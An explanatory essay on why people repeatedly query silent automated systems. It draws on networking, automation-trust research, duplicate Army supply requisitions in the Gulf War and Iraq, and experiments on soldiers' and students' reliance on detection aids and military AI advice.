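# Redundant queries to automated systems that do not report their actions

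## What no feedback means and when a repeated query is redundant

A redundant query is a question whose expected answer is worth less than the resources used in asking it. Over-querying is a pattern of such questions that takes up users' time or a system's capacity. People can also over-query a colleague or a help desk, but redundant queries are harder to identify with automated systems because many of them act without reporting what they did. Someone who gets no report often has a good reason to ask, and a sensible question looks the same to an observer as a redundant one. Automation has a broad meaning in this field. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines it as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

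For example, an office worker asks a booking program for a meeting room for eight people at two o'clock. The form goes blank and nothing else happens. The program may have booked a room, found none free, or still be searching, or it may never have received the request. The blank form looks the same in every case, even if the booking succeeded. The psychologist Donald Norman blamed missing feedback of this kind, more than automation itself, for the trouble people have with automatic equipment.

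### Receipt, progress, outcome and evidence

The least the program could send back is an acknowledgement, which confirms only that the request arrived. A progress report describes what the program is doing before it has finished ("searching the second floor"). An outcome report gives the result, whether that is a booked room or a failure to find one. Evidence for the outcome is something the worker can check that report against, such as the current entry in the building's calendar.

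Network engineers learned early that confirming receipt of a message does not confirm its outcome. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a signal to the sender every time it delivered a message. The signal helped control congestion, since at first the ARPANET would not accept another message for the same destination until the signal had come back. It was of little use to the programs that used the network, because a machine can receive a message and then crash before acting on it. The sender needs to know whether the action was carried out, and only the program responsible for the action can report that. The paper calls such a message an end-to-end acknowledgement, though by its content it is an outcome report.

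They allow one exception. If the receiving machine takes responsibility for completing the action when it accepts the message, then receipt amounts to a guarantee, and some applications need nothing more. This doesn't work when the receiving program may fail or refuse, or when the action should go ahead only if other machines succeed at theirs. Room booking has both problems, because "no room free" is an ordinary result and the worker may want the room only if the caterer is also available.

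Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk, splits it into packets and sends them over the network, and the second reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. Errors can occur at any of these steps, so the receiving program then reads the new copy back from disk and computes a checksum, a short number that will almost certainly differ if the contents differ. It returns that number to the first computer, which compares it with the checksum of the original. The transfer counts as successful only if the two match. Otherwise it starts again, and two or more failures on the same file suggest that some part of the system needs repair.

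A check can be accurate without being evidence of what people take it to show, as happened at MIT. A chain of local networks there tested every packet for damage on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined the networks. Programmers knew this and assumed that transmission was reliable. But one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between its internal buffers, where no checksum covered the data. Source files of an operating system passed through that gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

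Progress reports are harder to value. Saltzer and colleagues describe a useful one, in which the receiving program returns a checksum of the part of the file it has so far, so that the sender can resend only the bad portion. On a network that loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages gets through whole about 37 times in 100, and a file of 500 messages less than once in 100. Waiting until the end to check would therefore waste many transmissions. The early report helps because it arrives while there is still little to resend. A progress bar that would never change what anyone does next may be reassuring, but it seems to have little other value.

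### What people do when nothing comes back

The worker with the blank form can ask the program for the status of the booking without changing the booking. If the worker repeats the command instead, a program that has already reserved one room may reserve a second.

A common example from Saltzer and colleagues is the remote user who, "puzzled by lack of response", starts a new login to a time-sharing system (one computer that serves many people at once). Similarly, a machine that receives no reply cannot easily tell whether its partner has crashed or the acknowledgement is lost or late. If it resends the request and the partner had not crashed, the second request is a duplicate. The network cannot filter it out because the two requests look like different messages, so the receiving application has to recognise the duplicate. Whether a repeated command does harm depends largely on whether the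 application does this. Locking a door twice is harmless, but ordering a pallet of food twice produces two pallets. The repeated supply orders of the Gulf War are a large-scale example.

An independent check uses another source. For example, the worker can walk over to the room or telephone reception. This usually takes more effort than a query, but the program's mistakes don't affect the result. An independent check is not always possible, however. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mostly about industrial process control, points out that a computer may make decisions faster, and weigh more factors, than any operator can follow. Nobody can then check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly, and an operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without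 it. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

People may also abandon the system. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The office equivalent is giving up on the program and booking by telephone.

Operators may instead stop checking. According to Bainbridge, operators do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She draws on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants have tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so a count of checks may not show how closely people were watching.

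Stopping checks is most dangerous when a system compensates for its own faults. Automatic control can hold a reading steady while a problem grows, so everything looks exactly like normal operation to the operator until the problem can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

### When another query is worth making

A query is worth making when the chance of an undetected failure, multiplied by the loss that the answer would avert, exceeds the cost of asking. With p for the chance, L for the loss and c for the cost, the condition is

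p × L > c

Suppose querying the booking program takes the office worker 2 minutes, and an undetected failure would waste 60 minutes, mostly for other people waiting in the corridor while somebody looks for a room. If the program fails in 10% of cases, a query takes 2 minutes and saves 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so the worker should ask. Now suppose the program has sent a reliable outcome report and the chance of failure has dropped to 1%. Another query would still take 2 minutes but would save only 0.6 minutes on average, so it is redundant. With these times, the break-even chance of failure is 2/60, or one in thirty.

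A mediocre outcome report is enough to make a second query redundant here, at least while the stakes stay at an hour. Assume that the program always reports success when it has succeeded, and that it also wrongly reports success in a share f of its failures. Out of 100 bookings, 90 succeed and produce a success report, and another 10f fail and produce one as well. The chance that a booking with a success report has failed is therefore 10f / (90 + 10f). That chance is 1% when f is one eleventh, so to reach 1% the program has to detect ten of every eleven failures. It can miss three failures in ten and still get below the break-even point.

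An acknowledgement is much less useful. If every failure happens after the request has arrived, the program is equally likely to answer "received" whether the booking will succeed or fail. The chance of failure stays at 10%, so the worker has spent 2 minutes without preventing any failures or learning whether this booking will fail. Asking five more times would take another 10 minutes and not help either. An acknowledgement has some value if requests sometimes get lost on the way. If lost requests account for half of the failures, a query that can reveal only those saves 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, one minute more than it takes. Once the program has answered "received", though, another query of the same kind is worthless, even though about 5% of such bookings will still fail.

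So a worried user can be right to want information but wrong to ask this system for it. The calculation also assumes that the second answer could correct the first. If the program reads out the same stored status again, it repeats any error in that status. An independent check may then be worth the extra effort when another query is not.

L is the loss the answer would avert, which can be much smaller than the whole loss. A worker who learns at ten o'clock that a two o'clock room booking failed can find another room, but the same answer at one minute to two averts almost nothing. The chance of failure also changes with time, so a query ten seconds after a progress report is probably redundant, while the same query an hour later, with still no outcome report, may not be. If many people share the system, c should include the delay each query causes the others.

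The answer to a query doesn't show whether the query was redundant. In the example, nine out of ten first queries confirm that all is well, but each of these was worth making given what the worker knew at the time.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* similarly assigns a cost to how operators divide their attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculates the best pattern of looking. (Complacency here means monitoring automation poorly because of unwarranted satisfaction with it.) When the model was applied to earlier experimental data, monitoring was more "expensive" among people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit well with the view that they had simply grown complacent. In the model, the best pattern is also the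 same however reliable the automation is. Under the rule above, a lower chance of failure always lowers the value of asking, so the model's costs presumably depend on something else. This is some reason not to apply the simple rule to continuous monitoring, where a person glances at a display repeatedly instead of asking a single question.

### Trust, disuse and misuse

A stream of queries may not mean that the user does not trust the system. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is the match between that trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and under-trust, which they call distrust, is trust lower than the system's reliability warrants.

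Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined disuse as the neglect or underutilization of automation and misuse as overreliance on it, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, restates both in terms of gains and losses. Failing to rely on an aid is disuse when relying on it would have served the person better, and relying on it is misuse when ignoring it would have served the person better. Over-querying fits neither term very well, because a worker who asks five times about a booking and then uses the room has relied on the program, but with more effort than necessary.

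Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rarely the condition they want to detect occurs. The same problem can affect outcome reports. If a program fails once in 100 bookings, reports every failure, and also mistakenly reports failure for 5% of its successes, about five of every six failure reports are false. A user who queries each failure report may be behaving reasonably. Lee and See would describe this user's trust as having functional specificity, meaning that it distinguishes between parts of the system, since the user trusts the program to make bookings but doubts its messages about them.

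Frequent checking does not by itself show under-trust. Three imaginary workers might each query every booking for a different reason. The first has a program that fails one time in ten and sends no reports, and she knows this. The second has a program that fails one time in a hundred, but he believes it fails one time in ten. The third knows that her program fails one time in a hundred, but she would lose 600 minutes if a booking were missed, so a query still saves her 6 minutes on average. Their query logs would look the same, although only the second worker under-trusts his program.

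Attitude and conduct are only loosely linked. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray with a simulated juice pasteurization plant in which a subsystem failed periodically. One theory predicted that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly. Whatever happened to their trust, the participants rarely changed which subsystems they ran by hand and which they left on automatic.

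Abandonment is no clearer a signal. Bainbridge tells the night-shift story while discussing how skill matters to workers' status and to their confidence that they could take over if necessary. She does not present it as an example of operators who thought the automation was unreliable. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds that people may not recognise that they have both an automated and a manual option, or may misjudge the value of either. Both errors can lead to disuse by someone with no particular complaint about the automation.

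No established literature measures over-querying under that name. The evidence has to come from research on trust, monitoring and team communication, most of which was designed to answer other questions. Saltzer et al. call the repeated login common but don't give a frequency, and Bainbridge's plant example is an anecdote. The sampling model covers the burden of attending to a task, not of querying a system. Redundant queries can at best be inferred from these works. To count them directly, a researcher would have to record for each query what the user already knew, how likely a failure was then, how much harm a missed failure would have done, and whether the system could have given an answer that settled the matter.

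## Repeated supply orders in the Gulf War

During the Gulf War of 1990–91, US Army units in Saudi Arabia ordered spare parts from depots in the United States, waited, and often ordered the same parts again. *Materiel Distribution*, a study for the Army by Moore, Halliday and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, measured how long such orders took. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the backlogs at the depots. Neither study counted the repeat orders or how often units asked where their parts were. How common either was can therefore only be inferred, mostly from what officials and commanders said afterwards.

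The supply system was only partly automated. Computers passed orders along in batches, while people stored, packed and moved the goods. But for a unit in the desert, it worked much like the silent booking program, because the unit might hear nothing useful for weeks after placing an order.

### Where the unit lost sight of its order

A unit that needed a part tried local stock first. If the part was not there, its requisition (the Army's term for an order) went to a national inventory control point, where an item manager released the part from stock. A depot then packed it and sent it to a consolidation point, where workers combined it with other goods into larger loads for the port. Moore and colleagues found that a requisition took 6.6 days on average to reach the control point. The depot took 9.8 days to ship an item after receiving the release order. Processing took another 7.8 days at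 the consolidation point and 2.9 days at the port.

Much of the delay had ordinary causes. Some computer systems did not run every day, and some shut down for a day or more each month to produce management reports. Depots held back release orders, sometimes for one to three weeks, to even out their workload. At one installation, orders over $500 needed approval, and those over $2,500 needed further approval.

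The military's standard allowed five days for a high-priority item to reach a US port. According to the Army's figures, the average during the war was 35 days or more, including about 25 days in processing or on hold. All these items were in stock, so shortages don't explain the delay. Moore and colleagues analysed 18 months of raw order data and got a mean of 51 days. The Army agency that produced the lower figure had entered a 1 wherever a time was missing or negative. Moore and colleagues dropped those records, and they also counted the time until the goods left the port. Some orders took only days, but others took well over 150. A unit that needed several parts for one repair had to wait for the slowest one to arrive.

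While a part was still in the United States, Army computers could give its last known position but not an expected arrival date, and even the position was slow to reach units. Army officials told GAO that oversight and control of goods ended at the port of embarkation. Moore and colleagues found few usable records beyond that point because documentation "took a back seat to delivery".

Air cargo piled up at the port until logisticians lost track of both orders and goods. Staff repacked much of it into sea containers without documents and sent it by ship. This was one reason personnel had to open 25,000 of the 40,000 containers sent to Saudi Arabia to find out what was in them. Nobody knew where some expensive, high-priority items were until they came back to the United States months later.

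A part that reached Saudi Arabia could still go missing. Officials told GAO about urgent aviation parts that went to the wrong port and were lost for up to three weeks, and about others that sat in a holding area among general cargo. Some supplies went to units that had not ordered them. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2005), a later review that compared the Gulf War with the invasion of Iraq, reports that the Army had no procedure for recording incoming supplies and that in most cases nobody told a unit its order had arrived in the country.

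The most urgent orders could be the hardest to track. Many units sent high-priority requisitions by hand, outside the automated system, because they lacked the equipment to use it or needed the item badly. Depots could not tell these units whether or when their orders had been filled and shipped.

### From distrust to reordering

Officials told GAO that units eventually began submitting new requisitions because this was quicker than trying to find the original items in Saudi Arabia. Somebody could have checked for the items independently by searching the holding areas, but a second requisition took much less effort. GAO accepted that the repeat requisitions added to the depots' workloads and backlogs but did not say by how much.

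Moore and colleagues also list multiple reorders of the same part among the problems noted in Vietnam and Somalia, but they could not tell whether this happened in Korea. At least one Army brigade in the Gulf repaired no tanks with parts from the regular wholesale system during its whole deployment, which helps explain why commanders planned around that system. One brigade commander said he would order four tank engines for every one he needed, to be sure that one arrived. Moore and colleagues took this from a 1993 article in *U.S. News & World Report*, and it describes a policy, not a count of engines.

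The policy makes sense on fairly pessimistic assumptions. If the commander thought each engine had an even chance of arriving in time, independently of the others, a single order would fail half the time, while all four would fail only once in sixteen. But on average two engines would arrive, and the system would have to process four requests to meet one need.

Moore and colleagues describe a loop in which slow, uncertain and opaque service leads customers to distrust it. They then reorder, hoard, stockpile, strip parts from other equipment, trade among themselves or bypass the system. All of this uses up transport and slows deliveries further, which gives customers more reason for distrust. Moore and colleagues call the behaviour rational but counterproductive, which seems right here because the unit gets most of the benefit from a second order, while the depot and every other unit in the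 queue bear most of the burden.

Units could also mark an order as urgent. According to GAO, officials confirmed that most requisitions from the Gulf carried the high-priority code, so the code could not speed up the orders that most needed it. At first, the staff of the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies items common to all the services, filled these requisitions in the order they arrived.

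The loop can also work in reverse. United and American, though rival airlines, lend each other aircraft parts because each expects the other to return the favour and, more importantly, knows that a replacement will arrive quickly.

### How repeats lengthen a queue

A simple queue shows why a modest number of repeats can do so much damage. The figures here are an illustration, not Army data. Imagine one desk that handles orders one at a time. Orders arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. The average time from an order's arrival to its completion is then

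mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If the desk can handle 10 orders an hour and 6 arrive, the average delay is 15 minutes. With 8 arrivals it is 30 minutes, and with 9 it is 60. If customers repeat half of their 6 orders, arrivals rise to 9 and the delay quadruples, although the customers need no more parts than before.

Customers might repeat more of their orders as the wait grows, such as a third at 15 minutes, half at 30 minutes and two-thirds at an hour. In that case, the first repeats raise arrivals to 8 orders an hour and the wait to 30 minutes. Customers then send 9 orders an hour, which raises the wait to an hour. At that wait they send 10, which is all the desk can handle, and the queue grows without limit.

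In the model, a duplicate takes as much work as a genuine order, nobody cancels it when the original turns up, and every repeat is unnecessary. But some original orders were lost in the Gulf, and a second order may have been the only way to get the part.

### Slowness, silence and other causes

GAO blamed the depots' backlogs mainly on layoffs that continued while work increased, a $221 million automated facility that the Army had not finished testing, and overfull warehouses. At the New Cumberland depot in Pennsylvania, monthly requisitions rose by more than half, and some of the increase may have been duplicate orders. But at the Red River depot in Texas, requisitions rose only slightly while the shipping backlog grew from 9 days to 27, so duplicate orders are unlikely to have been the main cause there.

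It is also hard to say how much of the reordering was due to poor information, because deliveries were slow too, and either problem could have led units to reorder. The Department of Defense emphasised the delays. According to GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2003), the department told Congress in April 1992 that long processing times had led to a loss of confidence in the supply system, abuse of priority codes and multiple requisitions.

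Delivery speed matters on its own. Before the war, the military system took 13 to 23 days to deliver parts for Caterpillar equipment within the United States, while Caterpillar itself took one or two. The company estimated that about half of the military's requisitions for its parts bypassed the military wholesale system, and Moore and colleagues report that units often bought from dealers to get parts sooner. Better status messages would probably not have persuaded those units to return to the military system.

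In Somalia, units still reordered supplies even though the US and overseas distribution points had no backlogs, so congestion was evidently not necessary for reordering. But supplies still went missing and some orders took far longer than others, so Somalia, like the Gulf War, does not show whether units reordered because they got no status or because orders were slow. A better test, which GAO did not do, would compare the urgent Gulf War orders that units sent by hand, and for which they got no status, with automated orders that took equally long.

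Repeated orders also occur without weeks of silence beforehand. GAO's *Defense Inventory* (1991) found that customers of the Defense Logistics Agency submitted more than one requisition for the same item on the same day about 755,000 times. The count appears to come from peacetime, since the report's cost figures are for fiscal 1989. Different sections of a base may have ordered separately, or people may have ordered as each need came up. The practice was still expensive. The agency spent about $85.5 million filling 5.7 million low-value requisitions, or roughly $15 each, and charged customers about $4 each.

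Some repeats came from outdated stock records. When an item got a new stock number, the number might not reach a base's computer for six to nine months. Base staff would think they had received the wrong item and return it, the depot would send it again, and the cycle could continue. Moore and colleagues class this with repetitive requisitions, but it was caused by a slow catalogue update rather than an impatient customer.

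The air campaign in the same war suffered from missing information about damage rather than slow delivery. Pilots told GAO that they sometimes could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) concluded that the lack of timely damage assessments increased the risk of unnecessary repeat strikes. It also attributed the large tonnages of bombs used partly to missing assessments and partly to inaccuracy from high altitude. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) adds that analysts often assessed damage only after several strikes and produced assessments for just 357 of 862 strategic targets. GAO did not count the unnecessary strikes, and a second strike is not necessarily redundant if the first might have missed.

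### Asking without reordering

Under MILSTRIP, the US military's standard requisitioning procedure, a unit can ask about an order without placing another. It sends a follow-up with the order's document number and a code beginning with AF, which marks the message as a request for status only. If the supply source has no record of the order, it tells the unit, which can then decide whether to order again.

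If a follow-up has a code beginning with AT and the supply source has no record of the original order, the source treats the follow-up as a new order. This saves time when the original is lost, but it can create a duplicate if the original was filled and the record is missing. Depot officials told GAO about manual requisitions that staff had not posted as filled. If an order had no record at all, an AT follow-up could have led to a second shipment.

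In the queue example, suppose answering a status question takes a tenth as much work as filling an order. If customers ask about 3 of their 6 orders each hour instead of repeating them, the average time for an order rises from 15 minutes to about 16, rather than 60. But the answer must be informative, because a unit that learns only that its order left the depot three weeks ago may reorder anyway.

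Requiring people to wait before following up keeps them from asking about orders that are probably still on their way. This works best when delivery times are predictable. When the delivery standard was five days but the mean was 51, a unit that followed up on the sixth day would often be asking about an order that was just slow. A much longer wait would avoid those questions but leave lost orders undiscovered for weeks.

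### Radio tags in Iraq

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the military could attach radio tags to containers and pallets. Each tag continuously transmits information identifying the contents, which handheld scanners or fixed readers along the supply route can pick up. These readings track the shipment's progress and should also spare staff from opening containers. US Central Command required tags whenever feasible.

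GAO found that many requisitions were still being duplicated and units were bypassing the supply system because supplies were hard to track, but again it gave no count of the duplicates. Its findings were preliminary. The auditors had visited Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar but not Iraq, and had not verified all the data. Units had used the tags inconsistently, and many personnel lacked training in them. Some tracking systems could not exchange information or transmit it far enough. GAO also found a $1.2 billion gap between the supplies shipped to Army activities in the region and those the activities acknowledged receiving.

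GAO reported in August 2005 that some tags carried incomplete information, so staff still had to open and sort shipments. Seventeen containers of ready-to-eat meals sat at a supply base in Iraq for more than a week because nobody there knew about them. Marine Corps officials who could not see supplies moving towards them lost trust in the system. The Army came closest to blaming the lack of status information specifically, saying its logisticians lost confidence because unreliable communications kept them from monitoring their requisitions. The Army planned to give them satellite terminals for sending and tracking orders, and to put text-messaging equipment in supply trucks, but had not fully funded either.

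Units lacked supplies as well as information. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (April 2005) reviewed nine items and found shortages of seven. In August 2003 the Army had 505 tyres for five-ton trucks in stock, while worldwide demand was 4,828 a month. With an accurate report, a unit could have learned that no tyre was coming soon and perhaps not repeated its order, but the shortage would have remained.

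## Soldiers and target-detection aids

Users of target-detection aids always see the aid's result, unlike units waiting for tank engines in Saudi Arabia, which often had no idea what had happened to their orders. In a series of studies sponsored by the US Army, people looked for a camouflaged soldier in a photograph while an automated aid indicated whether one was there. They did not always know how often the aid was right. "Feedback" in these studies means information about the aid's accuracy, sometimes along with the person's own score, rather than a report of what the aid did.

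The office worker would learn from an outcome report whether today's room is booked, and from Army-style feedback that the program fails in one case out of ten. Either can change her estimate of the chance of an undetected failure, and so whether a query is worth making. But participants in the photograph studies could not question the aid, so the studies are relevant to over-querying only through what they show about under-trust.

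### A soldier on screen for three-quarters of a second

In a task that Dzindolet and colleagues describe in their report for the Army Research Laboratory, students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half of the slides contained one soldier, sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden, and each slide stayed on screen for about three-quarters of a second. The experimenters described the aid as a computer routine that scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students then had as long as they liked to answer, and they rated their confidence in their answer.

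In one experiment, students judged about 200 slides and saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Depending on the group, the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and 13% of the time when it was right, which they counted as disuse.

These are error probabilities, not shares of students, and the larger one does not necessarily produce more mistakes. If both probabilities held at every level of accuracy, students using an aid that is right on 75 slides out of 100 would make about 7 mistakes on the 25 slides it got wrong and about 10 on the 75 it got right. With an aid that is right on only 60, they would make about 11 mistakes on the 40 it got wrong and about 8 on the 60 it got right. The misuse figure probably also overstates reliance, because a student who overlooks a soldier that the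 aid also missed counts as misusing the aid, even if she ignored it.

The students did not rely more on the accurate aids than on the poor ones. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that the students might have done so if they had received information about the aid's accuracy throughout the task, instead of only near the start.

In experiments from 1999, the students answered before seeing the aid's verdict. After 200 slides, some learned how many errors they and the aid had made. All then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly selected slides, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. In a separate 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored the aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they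 had over 200 trials.

Dzindolet and colleagues regard the comparison as indirect evidence that people disuse an aid unless they see its verdict first. Their caution seems right, because the experiments differed in more than the order of events. One measured errors slide by slide, while the other recorded a single choice about payment. That choice also involved little money. If a student had made 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid had made 20, ten slides would earn $4.50 on average with the aid's answers and $4.00 with the student's. A student might reasonably give up 50 cents to be paid for their own work.

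Some of the students' written explanations support this. In one experiment, participants could have either an automated aid or a human one, and 9 of those with the automated aid (17%) wrote that they felt morally obliged to rely on themselves, compared with 24 (44%) of those with a human aid. Nearly a quarter of participants in one of the experiments explained their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves, which is closer to under-trust. When the feedback showed that student and aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% of the students who relied on themselves wrote, correctly, that they would earn no more by relying on the aid, so their choice was not disuse.

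Before the task, the students expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and a human aid to make about 46. Such high expectations of the automated aid may have made its actual errors more disappointing. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) extended the comparison between human and automated aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma.

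### Misjudging the aid and overriding it anyway

Feedback on accuracy should help a person who has the wrong idea of how good the aid is. It is less clear why it would help someone who already knows.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes appraisal errors from action errors. An appraisal error is a wrong estimate of how well the automated or manual option will perform, while an action error is knowingly choosing the option with the worse expected result. Later work calls the second kind an intent error, which Cornelius (2025), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, defines as knowingly choosing an option with a lower probability of success.

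Two hypothetical students each make 40 errors in 200 slides, and their aid makes 20. The first relies on herself because she believes that the aid makes 60 errors. If she learns the true figure and believes it, she has a reason to change her mind. The second relies on himself even though he already knows that the aid makes half as many errors as he does. Better information about its accuracy won't change his behaviour, but he might change it if the reward were larger or if he stopped regarding the aid as a rival.

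The two students are hard to tell apart in practice, since both choose their own answers. The 81% who did so after favourable feedback may include some who didn't believe the feedback or thought they would do better next time. Those students would still be making an appraisal error.

Feedback seems to correct some appraisal errors. Dzindolet and colleagues report a 2000 experiment with the same task in which disuse fell when students learned, after each slide or at the end, that the aid was doing better than they were.

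One proposed cause of intent errors is competition with the machine. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) hypothesised that people become less willing to use automation as they invest more in their own unaided performance. They call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

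The stakes may also affect disuse, but Dzindolet and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction. They argue that people work harder and rely less on automation when a result is important, so disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse in combat. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. Yet they also predict that larger rewards or penalties in their own experiments would have reduced disuse. None of those experiments varied the stakes, so the prediction was untested at the time.

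Intent errors could plausibly occur with queries too. The office worker may know that the booking program fails once in 100 times and that a query isn't worth two minutes of her time, but still ask because she likes to be sure, so publishing the failure rate would not stop her. This is an extrapolation, because the students chose between two sets of answers and could not ask again.

### Feedback after every decision

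Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested feedback more systematically, with 80 students at Tel Aviv University. In a simulated factory quality-control task, the students looked at pictures of vertical bars and decided from the bars' length whether to pass a product or sort it out. Half the products were faulty. One second after each picture appeared, an automated aid displayed "Pass" or "Sort out". A correct decision earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, and each point was a ticket in a lottery for cash prizes.

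Half of the students had an aid that was better than they were at telling good products from faulty ones, and the other half had one that was worse. In each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right, and others did not. Everyone had received this feedback during training, including during 80 practice trials with the aid. The experiment therefore compared continued feedback with feedback that stopped, which makes any difference between the groups more impressive.

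Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance with d′, a standard measure of how well a person or system distinguishes two kinds of case. A d′ of zero means performance no better than guessing. If good and faulty products are equally common and the judge favours neither answer, the share of correct decisions is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximate percentages below come from that formula.

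| Who decided | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better aid alone | 2.60 | 90% |
| Student with better aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| Student with better aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Worse aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Student with worse aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| Student with worse aid and feedback | 1.61 | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not perform significantly better than students working alone. They would have done better by copying the aid every time. With feedback, they came close to its accuracy, a gain of about ten correct decisions over the 200 trials. Feedback did not help students with the worse aid. They kept following some of its advice and did slightly worse than they would have without the aid.

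The trust ratings in Wiczorek and Meyer's results show no effect of feedback, although they write in their abstract that feedback worked by raising trust. Students with the better aid rated their trust at 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without. Feedback did raise their confidence in their decisions, from 3.2 to 4.0. Students who trusted the aid more after training tended to rely on it more later, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.31). Reliance can therefore change a good deal while trust stays the same, so poor reliance alone is weak evidence of under-trust.

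Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students saw the task as teamwork and thought both partners should contribute. This would explain why the students gave too little weight to a good aid and too much to a bad one. The researchers recommend making it clear who is responsible for which decisions, or using aids that show how certain each judgment is. Showing certainty seems especially useful where feedback is slow. In a factory, it may quickly become clear whether a product was faulty, but many operators get at best a summary long after their decisions.

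### Cadets and Israeli personnel

Students playing for coupons or lottery tickets may behave differently from soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

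In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The difference held up in a statistical model of the trials in which the AI was wrong, with an estimated chance of following the bad advice of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made little difference to the public. The cadets' trust therefore appears well calibrated.

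The samples differed in other ways, though. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The public also identified only 52% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the cadets identified 77%. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The model adjusted for practice scores, which partly addresses this concern.

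Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. This would suggest widespread under-trust in both groups, but the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI and the participant agreed. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and random advice should have done so only about half the time. Yet 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, would produce about 519 trials before any were excluded, and the analysis contains 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and the analysis contains 1,592. Many supposed rejections may therefore come from people who were already right and had nothing to change. This is less of a problem for the results on wrong advice, since those participants did have to change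 their answers.

Even a genuine refusal to switch answers does not necessarily show too little trust in the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The study came close to testing what people do when a system is silent. In some rounds, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they received no advice. But the survey moved on to the next aircraft without letting them revise their answer, ask again or look for another source.

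*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a more realistic system, a replica of an AI system that the military uses to recommend targets, in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

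The difference in approval rates doesn't establish that participants under-trusted the system, because its recommendations may not have deserved as much confidence as the officers' did. A person may also want stronger evidence before approving a strike that is likely to kill civilians, whatever the source of the recommendation. Closing the gap doesn't prove that the decisions improved, because an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Shereshevsky himself warns against drawing too much from a single study. The extra information covered the grounds for a recommendation, not what happened after someone acted on it, and the published results describe approvals rather than questions to the system.

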